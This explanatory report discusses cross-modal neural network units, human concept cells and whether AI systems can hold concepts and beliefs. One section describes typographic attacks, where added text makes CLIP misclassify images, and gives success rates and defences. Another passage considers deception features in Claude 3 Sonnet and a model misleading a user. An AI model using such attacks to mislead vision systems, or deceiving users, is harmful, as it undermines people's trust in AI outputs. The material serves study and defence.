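# Cross-Modal Network Units, Concept Possession and the Ascription of Belief to AI Systems

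## What network units, concepts and beliefs are

Some artificial neural networks take in more than one kind of input, such as pictures, written text and sound, and researchers sometimes find a part of such a network that responds to the same thing in several of these forms. Suppose that one part becomes active for photographs of lighthouses, pencil drawings of lighthouses and the written word "lighthouse", but not for church towers or the word "harbour". Does the network have the concept of a lighthouse? If so, can it also have beliefs about lighthouses, for instance that one stands on the headland in a particular photograph?

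These questions involve both the philosophy of mind and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks that produce their behaviour. The two fields use the word "concept" differently. A belief about lighthouses requires more than an active part of the network. The activity has to represent lighthouses, the system has to have the concept of a lighthouse, and it has to take some complete claim about lighthouses to be true. To know something or deceive someone, the system has to meet further conditions.

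### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of layers of simple elements called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples until the network does well at its task. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons has a separate activation at each token's position.

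*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the easy case of a neuron with a meaning. Its activation is large wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere, and changing the activation shifts the output towards or away from blue-related things. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several things that seem, to a human, unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

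That is one reason to look for meaning in combinations of neurons. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. In a layer of two neurons, "lighthouse" might correspond to both being equally active, and "harbour" to the first being twice as active as the second. Each concept is then a direction in the space that involves both neurons. A direction with a meaning is called a feature. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such directions to represent more features than they have neurons, although these features interfere with each other somewhat.

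Nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their SAEs approximate the activation vector x at a token as

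x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is a number, zero or greater, for how strongly that direction is present. The SAE's first layer computes the f's from x, and its second layer puts x back together from them. Training penalises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. It also penalises the sum of the f's, each multiplied by the length of its direction, and this second penalty drives most of the f's to zero. In the largest SAE n was about 34 million, yet on average fewer than 300 features were active at any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so a good part of what went on in that layer may have escaped the description. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active at all over a sample of ten million tokens.

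Templeton and colleagues call every element of the SAE's wide layer a feature. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if it also makes a causal difference to what the model does. The difference matters because an SAE could produce a convenient description of activations that has little to do with how the network works. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises this worry. Classical theorems guarantee that a method of this kind recovers the true directions when each activation combines very few of them and the combinations vary enough. But features in real networks tend to occur together, which breaks the second assumption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats SAE directions as candidate estimates of the true directions.

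Single neurons remain an alternative to SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, which process each position separately, give as sparse a description as SAE features do. Because the matter is still open, this report uses the neutral word "unit" for any part of a network to which somebody has assigned a meaning, whether a neuron or a feature. A cross-modal unit is one that responds to the same thing in two or more modalities (kinds of input).

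### How pictures and words come to share a space

Contrastive training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, is one explanation for how cross-modal units can exist even though the pixels of a photograph have nothing obvious in common with the letters of a word. CLIP has separate encoder networks for images and text, which produce vectors of the same length. In training, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions and computes the similarity of every image vector to every caption vector. Training then adjusts the weights so that matching pairs score higher and mismatched pairs lower. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) gives the size of the training set as 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. After training, the vector for a photograph of a lighthouse is more similar to the vector for "a photo of a lighthouse" than to the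 vectors for other phrases.

*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes how the image vectors and text vectors of CLIP-style models tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, even though they can be compared. CLIP's image encoder receives only images, so a unit in it can respond to a written word only when the word appears in the picture, for example on a road sign.

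A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can also be built by attaching an image encoder to a language model. The encoder's output enters the language model at extra positions alongside the words. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) traced 32 kinds of object, with four photographs of each, through a model of this design. The object's name became easier to read from the internal states in deeper layers, both in the encoder and at the image positions inside the language model.

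To compare how a model represents a concept in images and in text, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) built one direction for each concept from image positions and another from text. It then checked whether the text direction nearest to each image direction stood for the same concept. At layer 13 this was true of only 4% of the concepts, but the share rose to about a third by layer 37 and about two thirds by layer 53. Yet when the text-derived direction was added at the 256 image positions, the model never reported the concept as either seen or thought, at any layer or strength. So two directions can evidently be close together without being interchangeable for the rest of the network.

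### When a unit represents something

People who build neural networks often call any internal state a representation. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) find that naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The information condition is that the state reliably carries information about what it represents. The use condition is that the system's later processing relies on that information.

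Their worked example is grammatical number. "The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are", not "is", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. Suppose someone proposes that a certain pattern of activations in a language model represents whether the subject is singular or plural. To test the information condition, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts the subject's number. If the probe also does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain that information.

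Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, spells out why a probe is the right instrument. Write Z for the property (singular or plural) and h for the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

which is the uncertainty about Z beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. A low error therefore guarantees that the activations carry a good deal of information.

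Being able to decode information from a model does not guarantee that the model relies on it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word they spelled from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

To test the use condition, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the activation that shows how the output depends on it. Steering adds to a unit's activation and ablation removes it. In the number example, the intervention would remove only the information about number. One method trains a linear probe, removes the activations' component along the direction the probe reads, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. Millière and Buckner report that erasing number information impairs a model's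 subject–verb agreement, which is strong evidence that the model uses that information.

Removing one kind of information while leaving everything else in place is hard. Harding points out that the same activations may also carry, say, the grammatical structure of the sentence, and if the ablation damages that as well, bad agreement afterwards proves little. Her example comes from BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. Given "The man with the children" followed by a blank and "at us", BERT rates "waves" above "wave". If BERT uses number information to choose the verb, an ablation that removes only that information should leave the two verbs with roughly equal probability. That specific result would be much better evidence than a general drop in performance.

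Both tests gave positive results for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports that probes recovered the state of the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations to flip a square, the model switched to moves that were legal on the altered board.

Single units in older image classifiers have done less well. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a similar pair of tests. The unit must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering the unit must disrupt the concept's role in the prediction. He then reviews a well-known attempt to match units to labelled regions of images. An overlap of 4% counted as a match, and even the best examples shown reached only 30%. In one network, as many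 as 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. These results show that a unit can be given a concept's label on weak evidence, but they concern image classifiers from 2017 and 2018 and leave open how features in current models would do.

By these tests, the lighthouse case at the beginning provides less evidence than it seemed to. The photographs, drawings and words all bear on the information condition, but the description omits what the network does with the unit.

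A state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, false representation would be impossible. Looser definitions face the disjunction problem. If flies and sometimes bees set off the same state in a frog, the state could be said to represent flies-or-bees, and it would then always be right. The usual answer is that a state represents what it has the function of responding to, and that a history of selection fixes the function. For animals this selection is evolution, and for a network it could be training.

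Researchers can then look for misrepresentation. If the model produces a plural verb for a singular subject and the probe classifies the activations as plural, the model probably misrepresented the subject's number, and this error led to the wrong verb. Millière and Buckner suggest checking this by shifting the activations to the value that the probe classifies as singular. If the model then produces the correct verb, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the original activation was a misrepresentation.

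*Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees with Harding about whether the possibility of error should be a criterion for representation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures, so a test for representation can do without that criterion. This may well be correct about testing, but representation still requires a standard of correctness, because a state that could never count as mistaken is no more about lighthouses than about lighthouses-or-chimneys.

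### Having a concept

So far this section has discussed parts of a system. Philosophers call the thing that carries a representation's content its vehicle. The content is what the representation is about, and it determines when the representation is correct. Harding says that her criteria cover only representations by components of a system, not what a whole person, or anything comparable, represents. Concept possession belongs to the whole thinker, and is the capacity to think about something as such. A sailor's child who has seen the white tower on the point every day can think about it as "that tower" long before she can think of it as a lighthouse.

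A unit carries content, but it no more possesses a concept than a word in a notebook does. Only the system that contains the unit could possess the concept. A system might also possess the concept of a lighthouse without any single unit that stands for lighthouses, if many parts of the network together provide the capacity.

The definition of "concept" in interpretability research does not include this distinction. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts and that need not match any human category. This definition serves their purposes well, and whatever the lighthouse photographs, drawings and word have in common for the network will probably meet it. But the definition does not refer to a thinker, so the claim that a network "contains the concept of a lighthouse", in this sense, describes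 its internal information and is not enough to conclude that the network can think about lighthouses.

Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, distinguishes two uses of the word "concept". It can mean all the information a person has about a category, or the mental representation they manipulate when they think about it. When Shea wonders what sport to play this week, his concept of sport in the second sense is one component of that thought, and it gives him access to facts about sports, to the movements involved and to how playing is likely to feel. A lighthouse unit could at most be a candidate for a concept in this second sense. The information about lighthouses would have to be stored elsewhere in the network, and the unit would have to give access to it.

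Accounts of concept possession disagree about what it takes to have a concept, such as the concept of a lighthouse. On causal and functional accounts, a thinker has the concept by having an internal state that lighthouses reliably cause, or whose function is to respond to them. Empiricists hold that thinkers form concepts by abstracting from how particular things look, sound or feel. Similarity-space accounts treat a concept as a region in a space where distance measures likeness, so lighthouses are closer to one another than to chimneys. On inferential-role accounts, having the concept means making the right inferences, such as the one from "that is a lighthouse" to "that is there to guide ships". Recombination accounts require the ability to combine the concept freely with others. Gareth Evans made this requirement precise in his Generality Constraint, and Shea illustrates it with a skiing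 crab in a graduation gown.

These accounts might be competing descriptions of the same thing, or they might describe different things that share a name. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, leans towards the second view. Sarah Fisher had asked whether language models lack concepts because they lack much of what human thinkers draw on, such as sensorimotor simulation and perhaps a cognitive map of space. Shea replied that "concept" is a theoretical term that people can define more or less demandingly. A demanding definition would require working memory, a shared mental workspace and control over one's own attention. A less demanding one might require only the capacity for general-purpose combination, in which case young children, computational systems and perhaps some other animals could have concepts.

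Shea also points out that a system with concepts only in the narrow sense does not thereby gain the powerful forms of inference that the richer set of abilities gives people. He allows that research may find one best definition, because there may be a sharp natural kind close to what these definitions describe. Until it does, an answer to the lighthouse question is complete only if it includes which abilities "concept" stands for. The answer is still not arbitrary, because each definition leaves a factual question about the network, and some definitions explain more than others.

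### From concepts to beliefs, knowledge and deception

The concept of a lighthouse is neither true nor false. A belief requires a complete content, such as that a lighthouse stands on the headland, which combines several concepts. It also requires an attitude, the stance that someone takes to a content. A person can believe that a lighthouse stands on the headland, suppose it for the sake of argument, hope for it or read it in a novel, and the content is the same in each case. A unit that responds to lighthouses could be equally active in all four cases, and its activity would then give no evidence of which of the attitudes, if any, the system has.

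Theories differ on what makes an attitude a belief, with some appealing to internal states and others to patterns of behaviour. The two conditions on representation, information and use, partly apply to belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) turns the information condition into a requirement of accuracy, because beliefs should carry information about the world by being true, and keeps a version of the use condition. Finding a probe that picks out true sentences is therefore a first step, and the next is to test whether the model's answers depend on what the probe has found.

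Knowledge requires a true belief, and most philosophers add that the belief must not be true by luck. In the ordinary sense of deception, the deceiver aims to make someone else believe what the deceiver takes to be false. Saying that an AI system deceived a user therefore implies claims about what the system took to be true and what it aimed to do.

A unit labelled "deception" does not settle either claim. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Many of the features they found respond both to instances of something and to abstract discussion of it. A deception feature of that kind might be just as active when the model summarises a crime novel as when it misleads a user.

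## Human neurons that respond to a person's face and name

Researchers found cross-modal units in human brains years before anyone found them in artificial networks. The human case is easier to judge in one respect, because nobody doubts that the people in these experiments have concepts.

### Recordings from epilepsy patients

Surgeons can sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing the tissue where the seizures start. To locate it, they implant electrodes deep in the brain for about a week, and fine wires at the tips can pick up the firing of individual cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from the medial temporal lobe of eight such patients. This region includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory.

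In a first session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The team identified which pictures had made a cell respond, and soon afterwards showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in them, mixed with other pictures. A typical set had 89 pictures, each shown six times for one second. The patients only had to report whether the picture contained a human face, so they did not need to identify whose face it was.

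The wires picked up 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that the analysis could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture. A response meant at least two spikes (electrical pulses) and a spike count more than five standard deviations above the resting level. On average, each responsive signal responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

To measure invariance, the team tested how well a cell's spike count separated pictures of one person from all other pictures. Each threshold on the count gives a hit rate (the share of that person's pictures above it) and a false-alarm rate (the share of other pictures above it). The area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate is 1 if every picture of the person produces more spikes than every other picture, and about 0.5 if the cell does not favour the person. The team also computed the area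 for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures, and called a cell invariant only if the area for the person's pictures was larger than all 99. Fifty-one cells met this criterion, 38 for people and the rest for landmarks, animals and food.

One cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures, not even those of her with the actor Brad Pitt. This gave it an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. Eight of the 132 cells responded to one person or thing and its written name, but to no other name.

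Because pictures and written names are both visual, Quian Quiroga and three co-workers added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). Some cells responded to the same person in pictures, print and speech, and this invariance increased along the processing stages of the medial temporal lobe. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a description of one such cell, which responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. These responses can form quickly. In *the legend of grandmother cells continues*, Zimmer reports that the team found cells that responded to the researchers themselves, whom the patients had met only a day or two earlier. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes an amygdala cell that responded to the smell of banana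 as well as to its picture and written name.

### Why these are probably not grandmother cells

Quian Quiroga rejects the idea that his results show the patient had only one cell for Halle Berry. If only one cell responded to each person, he points out, the chance of an electrode finding it would be close to zero. Neuroscientists call this one-cell view the grandmother-cell idea, after a joke. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* traces the joke to a lecture Jerome Lettvin gave at MIT in 1969. In his story, a surgeon erases all of a patient's memory of his mother by deleting the cell for her, then goes on to study grandmother cells.

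Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this into a calculation. Let a be the fraction of all the things a patient can recognise to which a given cell responds. For a grandmother cell, a is one divided by the number of those things. Suppose a cell sees S pictures and responds to s of them. If every value of a was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives its probability density as

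p(a | s) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. One response to 100 pictures makes 1% the most likely value. A cell that never responds is less informative, because it may simply not have seen the right picture, so the team used a version of the formula that treats all the cells in a session together.

The data came from 1,425 cells in 11 patients, and the average estimate of a, the fraction of cells that respond to a given picture, was 0.54%. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion cells, so roughly five million of them would respond to a typical picture. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them.

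A rough calculation shows that a one-to-one code fits the data badly. If each cell stood for one of 20,000 things, a set of 88 pictures would include the right thing for at most 88 in 20,000 cells, or about six of the 1,425. The team found about 270 responsive cells, or about eight per session over 34 sessions.

The exact figure of 0.54% is less secure. The model assumes that all cells share the same a, and it predicts about 16 responsive cells in a typical session, twice as many as the team found. The likely reason is that some cells respond to many things while many others respond to nothing, perhaps because they have another function. Leaving out half of the silent cells raises the estimate to 0.9%. Other biases would make the estimate too high. The patients mostly saw familiar things, which may activate more cells, and the wires miss cells that never fire during a session. Waydo and colleagues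 therefore treat their result as an upper bound. Even at 0.23%, the peak of their average curve, a typical picture would activate more than two million cells.

According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The Winfrey cell responded weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. This is the disjunction problem again, with Aniston-or-Kudrow in place of flies-or-bees, and the Aniston cell's firing alone cannot settle which content the cell has.

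A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same, because a cell whose activity has a meaning of its own cannot be part of a population code. But there may be a middle position, in which each cell is highly informative but cannot identify anyone alone. If each cell responds to 0.54% of people, one active cell would narrow 20,000 candidates to about 108, and a second, independent cell would leave fewer than one on average. Real cells are not fully independent, since the same ones tend to respond to related people, so the brain would need more than two.

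### Context, memory and sleep

Later experiments tested whether these cells' responses to a person depend on the situation. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn four short stories, two about each of two familiar people (or, in some sessions, places). In one story, the patient ran into the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Thirty-three cells responded more strongly to one of the two people or places, and only one of these cells fired differently depending on the story. When the patients retold the stories, none of the 22 cells the team could analyse did so. A decoder using all the recorded cells identified the person 84% of the time during learning, but it identified the story 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two stories about a person used the same photograph,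 which might explain the result during learning but not during recall, when the patients saw no picture of the person.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, tested a larger sample of 3,109 cells in 16 patients. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", and the patient then compared two pictures to answer it. Of the 597 cells that distinguished the pictures, 88% did so regardless of the question. A largely separate group of 200 cells distinguished the questions, and only 50 responded to particular combinations of picture and question. So the brain seems to represent the picture and the question mostly in separate groups of cells, and to combine them by having both groups active together.

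This independence may have limits. Donoghue (2023) compared the same cells in a working-memory task and a navigation task, and found some that responded to particular stimuli in the first and to serial position in the second. A cell may respond to the same thing across different stories but to something else when the task changes completely.

The cells also fire when the person or thing is absent. For *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), Niediek, Reber and colleagues made a picture story for each of 17 patients, using images that their cells had responded to. They found 314 cells that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to its written name. As the patients recalled the story in the evening, cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before the matching picture appeared.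 During slow-wave sleep that night, pairs of hippocampal cells for items in the story fired together more than pairs of unresponsive cells did, but their firing did not follow the order of the story. Niediek and colleagues suggest that the cells are pointers to knowledge stored in the cortex, and that their joint activity strengthens the links between items in a remembered episode.

### What the label "concept cell" claims

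The label can express a claim about correlation, memory or having a concept, and the evidence for each is very different. The correlation claim is that the cell's activity carries information about who or what is present, whether the patient sees a face or reads a name. The recordings establish this for the pictures and names the patients saw, so the cells meet what is called the information condition in work on artificial networks.

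A role for these cells in memory is plausible but less certain. They are active during recall, and Bausch and colleagues could decode both the picture and the question better on trials that the patient got right. But none of these experiments switched a cell on or off to see what changed, so the use condition remains untested. Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, makes the related point that a pattern of firing represents something only for whatever receives it, and one cell may send its signal to many receivers that use it differently. The cells probably don't initially recognise the face, because they fire late, about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, and people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can usually still perceive pictures normally.

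If Niediek and colleagues are right about pointers, the cells resemble a concept in the second of Shea's senses, a component of thought that gives access to stored information. Quanta Magazine describes a finding from Pieter Roelfsema's group that fits this. When a sentence used "he" to refer to the cartoon ogre Shrek, the pronoun activated the same cells as the name. A component of thought should behave in roughly this way, since the two words share only what they refer to in that sentence.

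We know that the patient has the concept of Halle Berry from what the patient can do, not from these recordings. The patient can recognise her in a new film, say what she does for a living, wonder whether she is taller than Jennifer Aniston, and change their mind about her after reading an interview. That evidence was available before the surgery and would have been just as good if the electrodes had missed every relevant cell. The Aniston cell did not respond to the pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, though the patient presumably still knew who she was.

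The experimenters relied on the patients' concepts to interpret the cells. One recording site responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted them as one landmark in their analysis. Given that identification, the response to the temple looks like part of the patient's mistake. The responses to the pictures alone would also fit a site that represented white buildings of a certain shape.

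We already know on other grounds that the patient has the concept, so the cell is evidence about how the brain realises it. This prior knowledge matters when comparing these cells with units in CLIP, as OpenAI's researchers did, because nobody had first established that CLIP has the concepts. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) also notes the resemblance between the cells and CLIP's units.

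### Whether invariance is a mark of having a concept

Even where other evidence is missing, invariance across modalities seems too strong to be a necessary condition for having a concept. People blind from birth learn that ripe tomatoes are red, that orange is more like red than like blue, and that nothing can be red and green all over. They can wonder whether a neighbour's car is red, ask, and draw conclusions from the answer. On any account that ties concepts to inference, they have the concept of red, even though nothing in their brains has ever responded to the sight of it.

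An empiricist would object that blind people have only a thinner concept of red, something like "the property that sighted people call red". David Hume thought that a blind man could form no notion of colours. This disagreement is about whether the experience of red is part of the concept, and a cell's response to both a colour and its name would not settle it. A defender of invariance could count speech and braille as the two modalities. Blind people could then meet the condition, but both modalities would carry words, so the test would no longer require them to recognise anything red. Many concepts that everyone shares, such as *seven* or *because*, have no characteristic look or sound.

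A cell's lack of invariance also doesn't show that the person lacks the concept. In the study by Niediek and colleagues, 228 of the 314 selective cells did not respond to the written name, but this is no reason to think that the patients failed to connect the names with the pictures.

Invariance is also not sufficient for being able to think about someone. Someone could connect a lamp to both a camera with face-matching software and a program that searches text for "Halle Berry". The lamp would light up for her face and her name and nothing else, so it would pass the 2005 test with an area of 1.00, but nobody would say that the device can think about her.

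The best defence of invariance is that the lamp copies one effect of abstraction but lacks what makes abstraction useful. Someone had to build each of the lamp's detectors and would have to build another for a new disguise. The patient's cell, by contrast, responded to Berry in a Catwoman costume, and other cells came to respond to the researchers within a day or two. More importantly, a representation that is the same across formats and situations lets a thinker carry information from one to another. Suppose a patient hears on the radio that Berry has broken her arm, and the next day sees a woman in dark glasses with her arm in plaster. If the name and the face lead to the same internal state, what the patient learned from the name is available when she sees the face. Rey and colleagues suggest that context-independent codes are well suited to this kind of inference and generalisation. Bausch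 and colleagues found that a decoder trained on the cells' activity under some questions could identify the pictures under others with 99.5% accuracy, so the information is at least in a form that could carry over.

This is a good reason to treat invariance as evidence of abstraction. Invariance is still not sufficient, because the reply depends on what the system goes on to do with the shared state, and the lamp fails on that point. The timing of the human cells is a further difficulty, because Niediek and colleagues think they become active after the patient has consciously recognised the person. If so, a cell could be invariant because it receives the result of recognition from elsewhere, much like a lamp connected to a very good recogniser. Changing the cells' activity during recall, and checking whether the patient's memories or inferences about that person change too, would help to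 show whether the cells do more than receive this result.

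## CLIP's Spider-Man and finance neurons

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported that some neurons in CLIP respond to a person or thing in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words, much as human concept cells do. To infer from such a neuron that CLIP has a concept, one must first establish what the neuron represents. The same researchers showed why this is difficult when they wrote dollar signs over a photograph of a dog and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

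### How the researchers found the neurons

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, concentrated on the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, which has thousands of neurons. To label a neuron, they searched a large set of images for its top-activating examples, the images that activated it most. They also drew English words as images and noted which activated it most. In another method, feature visualisation, a program creates a new image by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the image shows what the neuron responds to most strongly. When a neuron responds to several kinds of image, the result is often muddled, so the team added a term that pulls the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text.

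Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron among the top-activating examples. It responds to photographs of the superhero in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, spider-themed icons, and an image of the word "spider". The team contrasted it with a neuron in Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

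Such neurons are not rare. In a sample of 50, the team judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic with recognisable parts, and could not make sense of the other 6%. They worried that the term "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into the neurons, and compared them to topics instead. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for yellow responds to the words "banana" and "lemon" as well as to the colour.

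CLIP can recognise some things for which it has no dedicated neuron. In a post that accompanied the article, OpenAI reports that the researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP, which could often tell that a picture showed San Francisco and sometimes which neighbourhood. Yet they found no San Francisco neuron, and no neat combination of neurons for "California" and "city". The information is presumably encoded in a less obvious form, perhaps as a direction in CLIP's activation space. A list of single neurons is therefore a poor guide to what CLIP can distinguish.

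The evidence that CLIP uses these neurons is better than the evidence for the human cells, because the researchers could intervene. CLIP scores an image against a caption approximately as

score = xᵀWt / (|x| · |t|)

where x is the list of activations in this layer, t is the vector for the caption, and W is a matrix of learned weights. For a given caption, Wt gives each image neuron a weight. Goh and colleagues used these weights to find which neurons count most towards captions such as "I feel jealous". They then gave CLIP a blank image and raised the top neuron for each emotion artificially, and the score for the matching emotion word went up. For the finance neuron, the evidence comes from changes to the image.

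### Typographic attacks

The finance neuron responds to piggy banks, the words "price" and "cheap", and the string "$$$". A typographic attack adds text to a picture to change how a model classifies it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed such attacks after he noticed that the model was using text to classify images.

To measure how often these attacks succeed, the team printed a short text at the same eight positions on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They classified the photographs with a linear probe, a single layer of weights trained to assign ImageNet's labels from CLIP's activations. Before the attack, the probe classified 74.2% correctly. An attack succeeded if it changed the most likely class to the target. The word "trash" changed the label to waste container for 95.4% of the photographs, and "shark" changed it to great white shark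 for 62.2%. "Meow" changed it to Siamese cat for 46.5%, and "$$$" changed it to piggy bank for 36.4%.

The results for "meow" and "$$$" are more revealing because neither names its target. A system that copied any label it could read might be misled by "shark", but it would need some link between dollar signs and savings to be misled by "$$$". The attack does not isolate the finance neuron, though, because the added text must also change the activations of many other neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the attack's effect to the Stroop effect, in which people name the colour of a word more slowly if the word names a different colour. Unlike people, CLIP can't take longer over the hard cases, and it made many errors.

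Later models have inherited some of this weakness. According to *QuISE* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau traced it in 2022 to an entanglement of written and visual concepts in CLIP's image encoder. The test set *SCAM* (2025) uses nine people's photographs of real scenes with handwritten words in them, each paired with a clean version. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by 26% on average in this test. That average includes strong and weak models from 2025 and earlier, so it gives little idea of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

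Many current vision-language models still use a CLIP encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that text in an image biases these encoders towards what the words mean. To counter this, it alters the few components that carry most of the information about words. This needs no further training and made several recent models considerably more accurate under typographic attack. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) uses an encoder that accepts instructions, and improved robustness by instructing it to ignore the text.

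### What the finance neuron represents

Classifying a photograph of a dog as a "piggy bank" is wrong, but it is less clear whether the finance neuron is also wrong. If the neuron represents piggy banks, it misrepresents the photograph. If it represents piggy-banks-or-dollar-signs-or-related-things, it is right, because there are dollar signs in the picture, and the mistake happens later, in the probe. This is the disjunction problem, which also arises for a frog whose neural state might represent flies or flies-or-bees.

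Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan developed the best-known causal and functional answers. All three are externalists, who hold that what a state represents depends on its relations to the world outside the system. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) apply this tradition to AI. They argue that people who rely on AI systems presuppose that the systems can track things like creditworthiness or cancer, and that shared concepts would partly justify this presupposition.

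Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines information by probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

and the probability given k alone is less than 1, where k is what the receiver already knows. Goh and colleagues estimated a probability of this kind for a Donald Trump neuron. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Of the images that took it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. This is a very selective neuron, but the figure is still less than 1, and "related to Trump" covers much more than Trump himself.

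The finance neuron would probably be a far worse signal for piggy banks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one training image in 100,000 shows a piggy bank and one in 1,000 shows dollar signs, and that the neuron responds equally to both. When the neuron was active, the image would show a piggy bank only about one time in a hundred. At most, the neuron's activity would carry the information that the image shows one or the other, which is true of the dog photograph.

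To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period and can be mistaken afterwards. Fodor objected that if bees would also have set off the frog's state during learning, then the state indicated flies-or-bees all along. The objection applies to CLIP, whose training images came from the internet and must actually have included plenty of price tags and sale signs. On Dretske's proposal, the neuron misrepresents the dog photograph only if dollar signs were practically absent from the images that shaped it.

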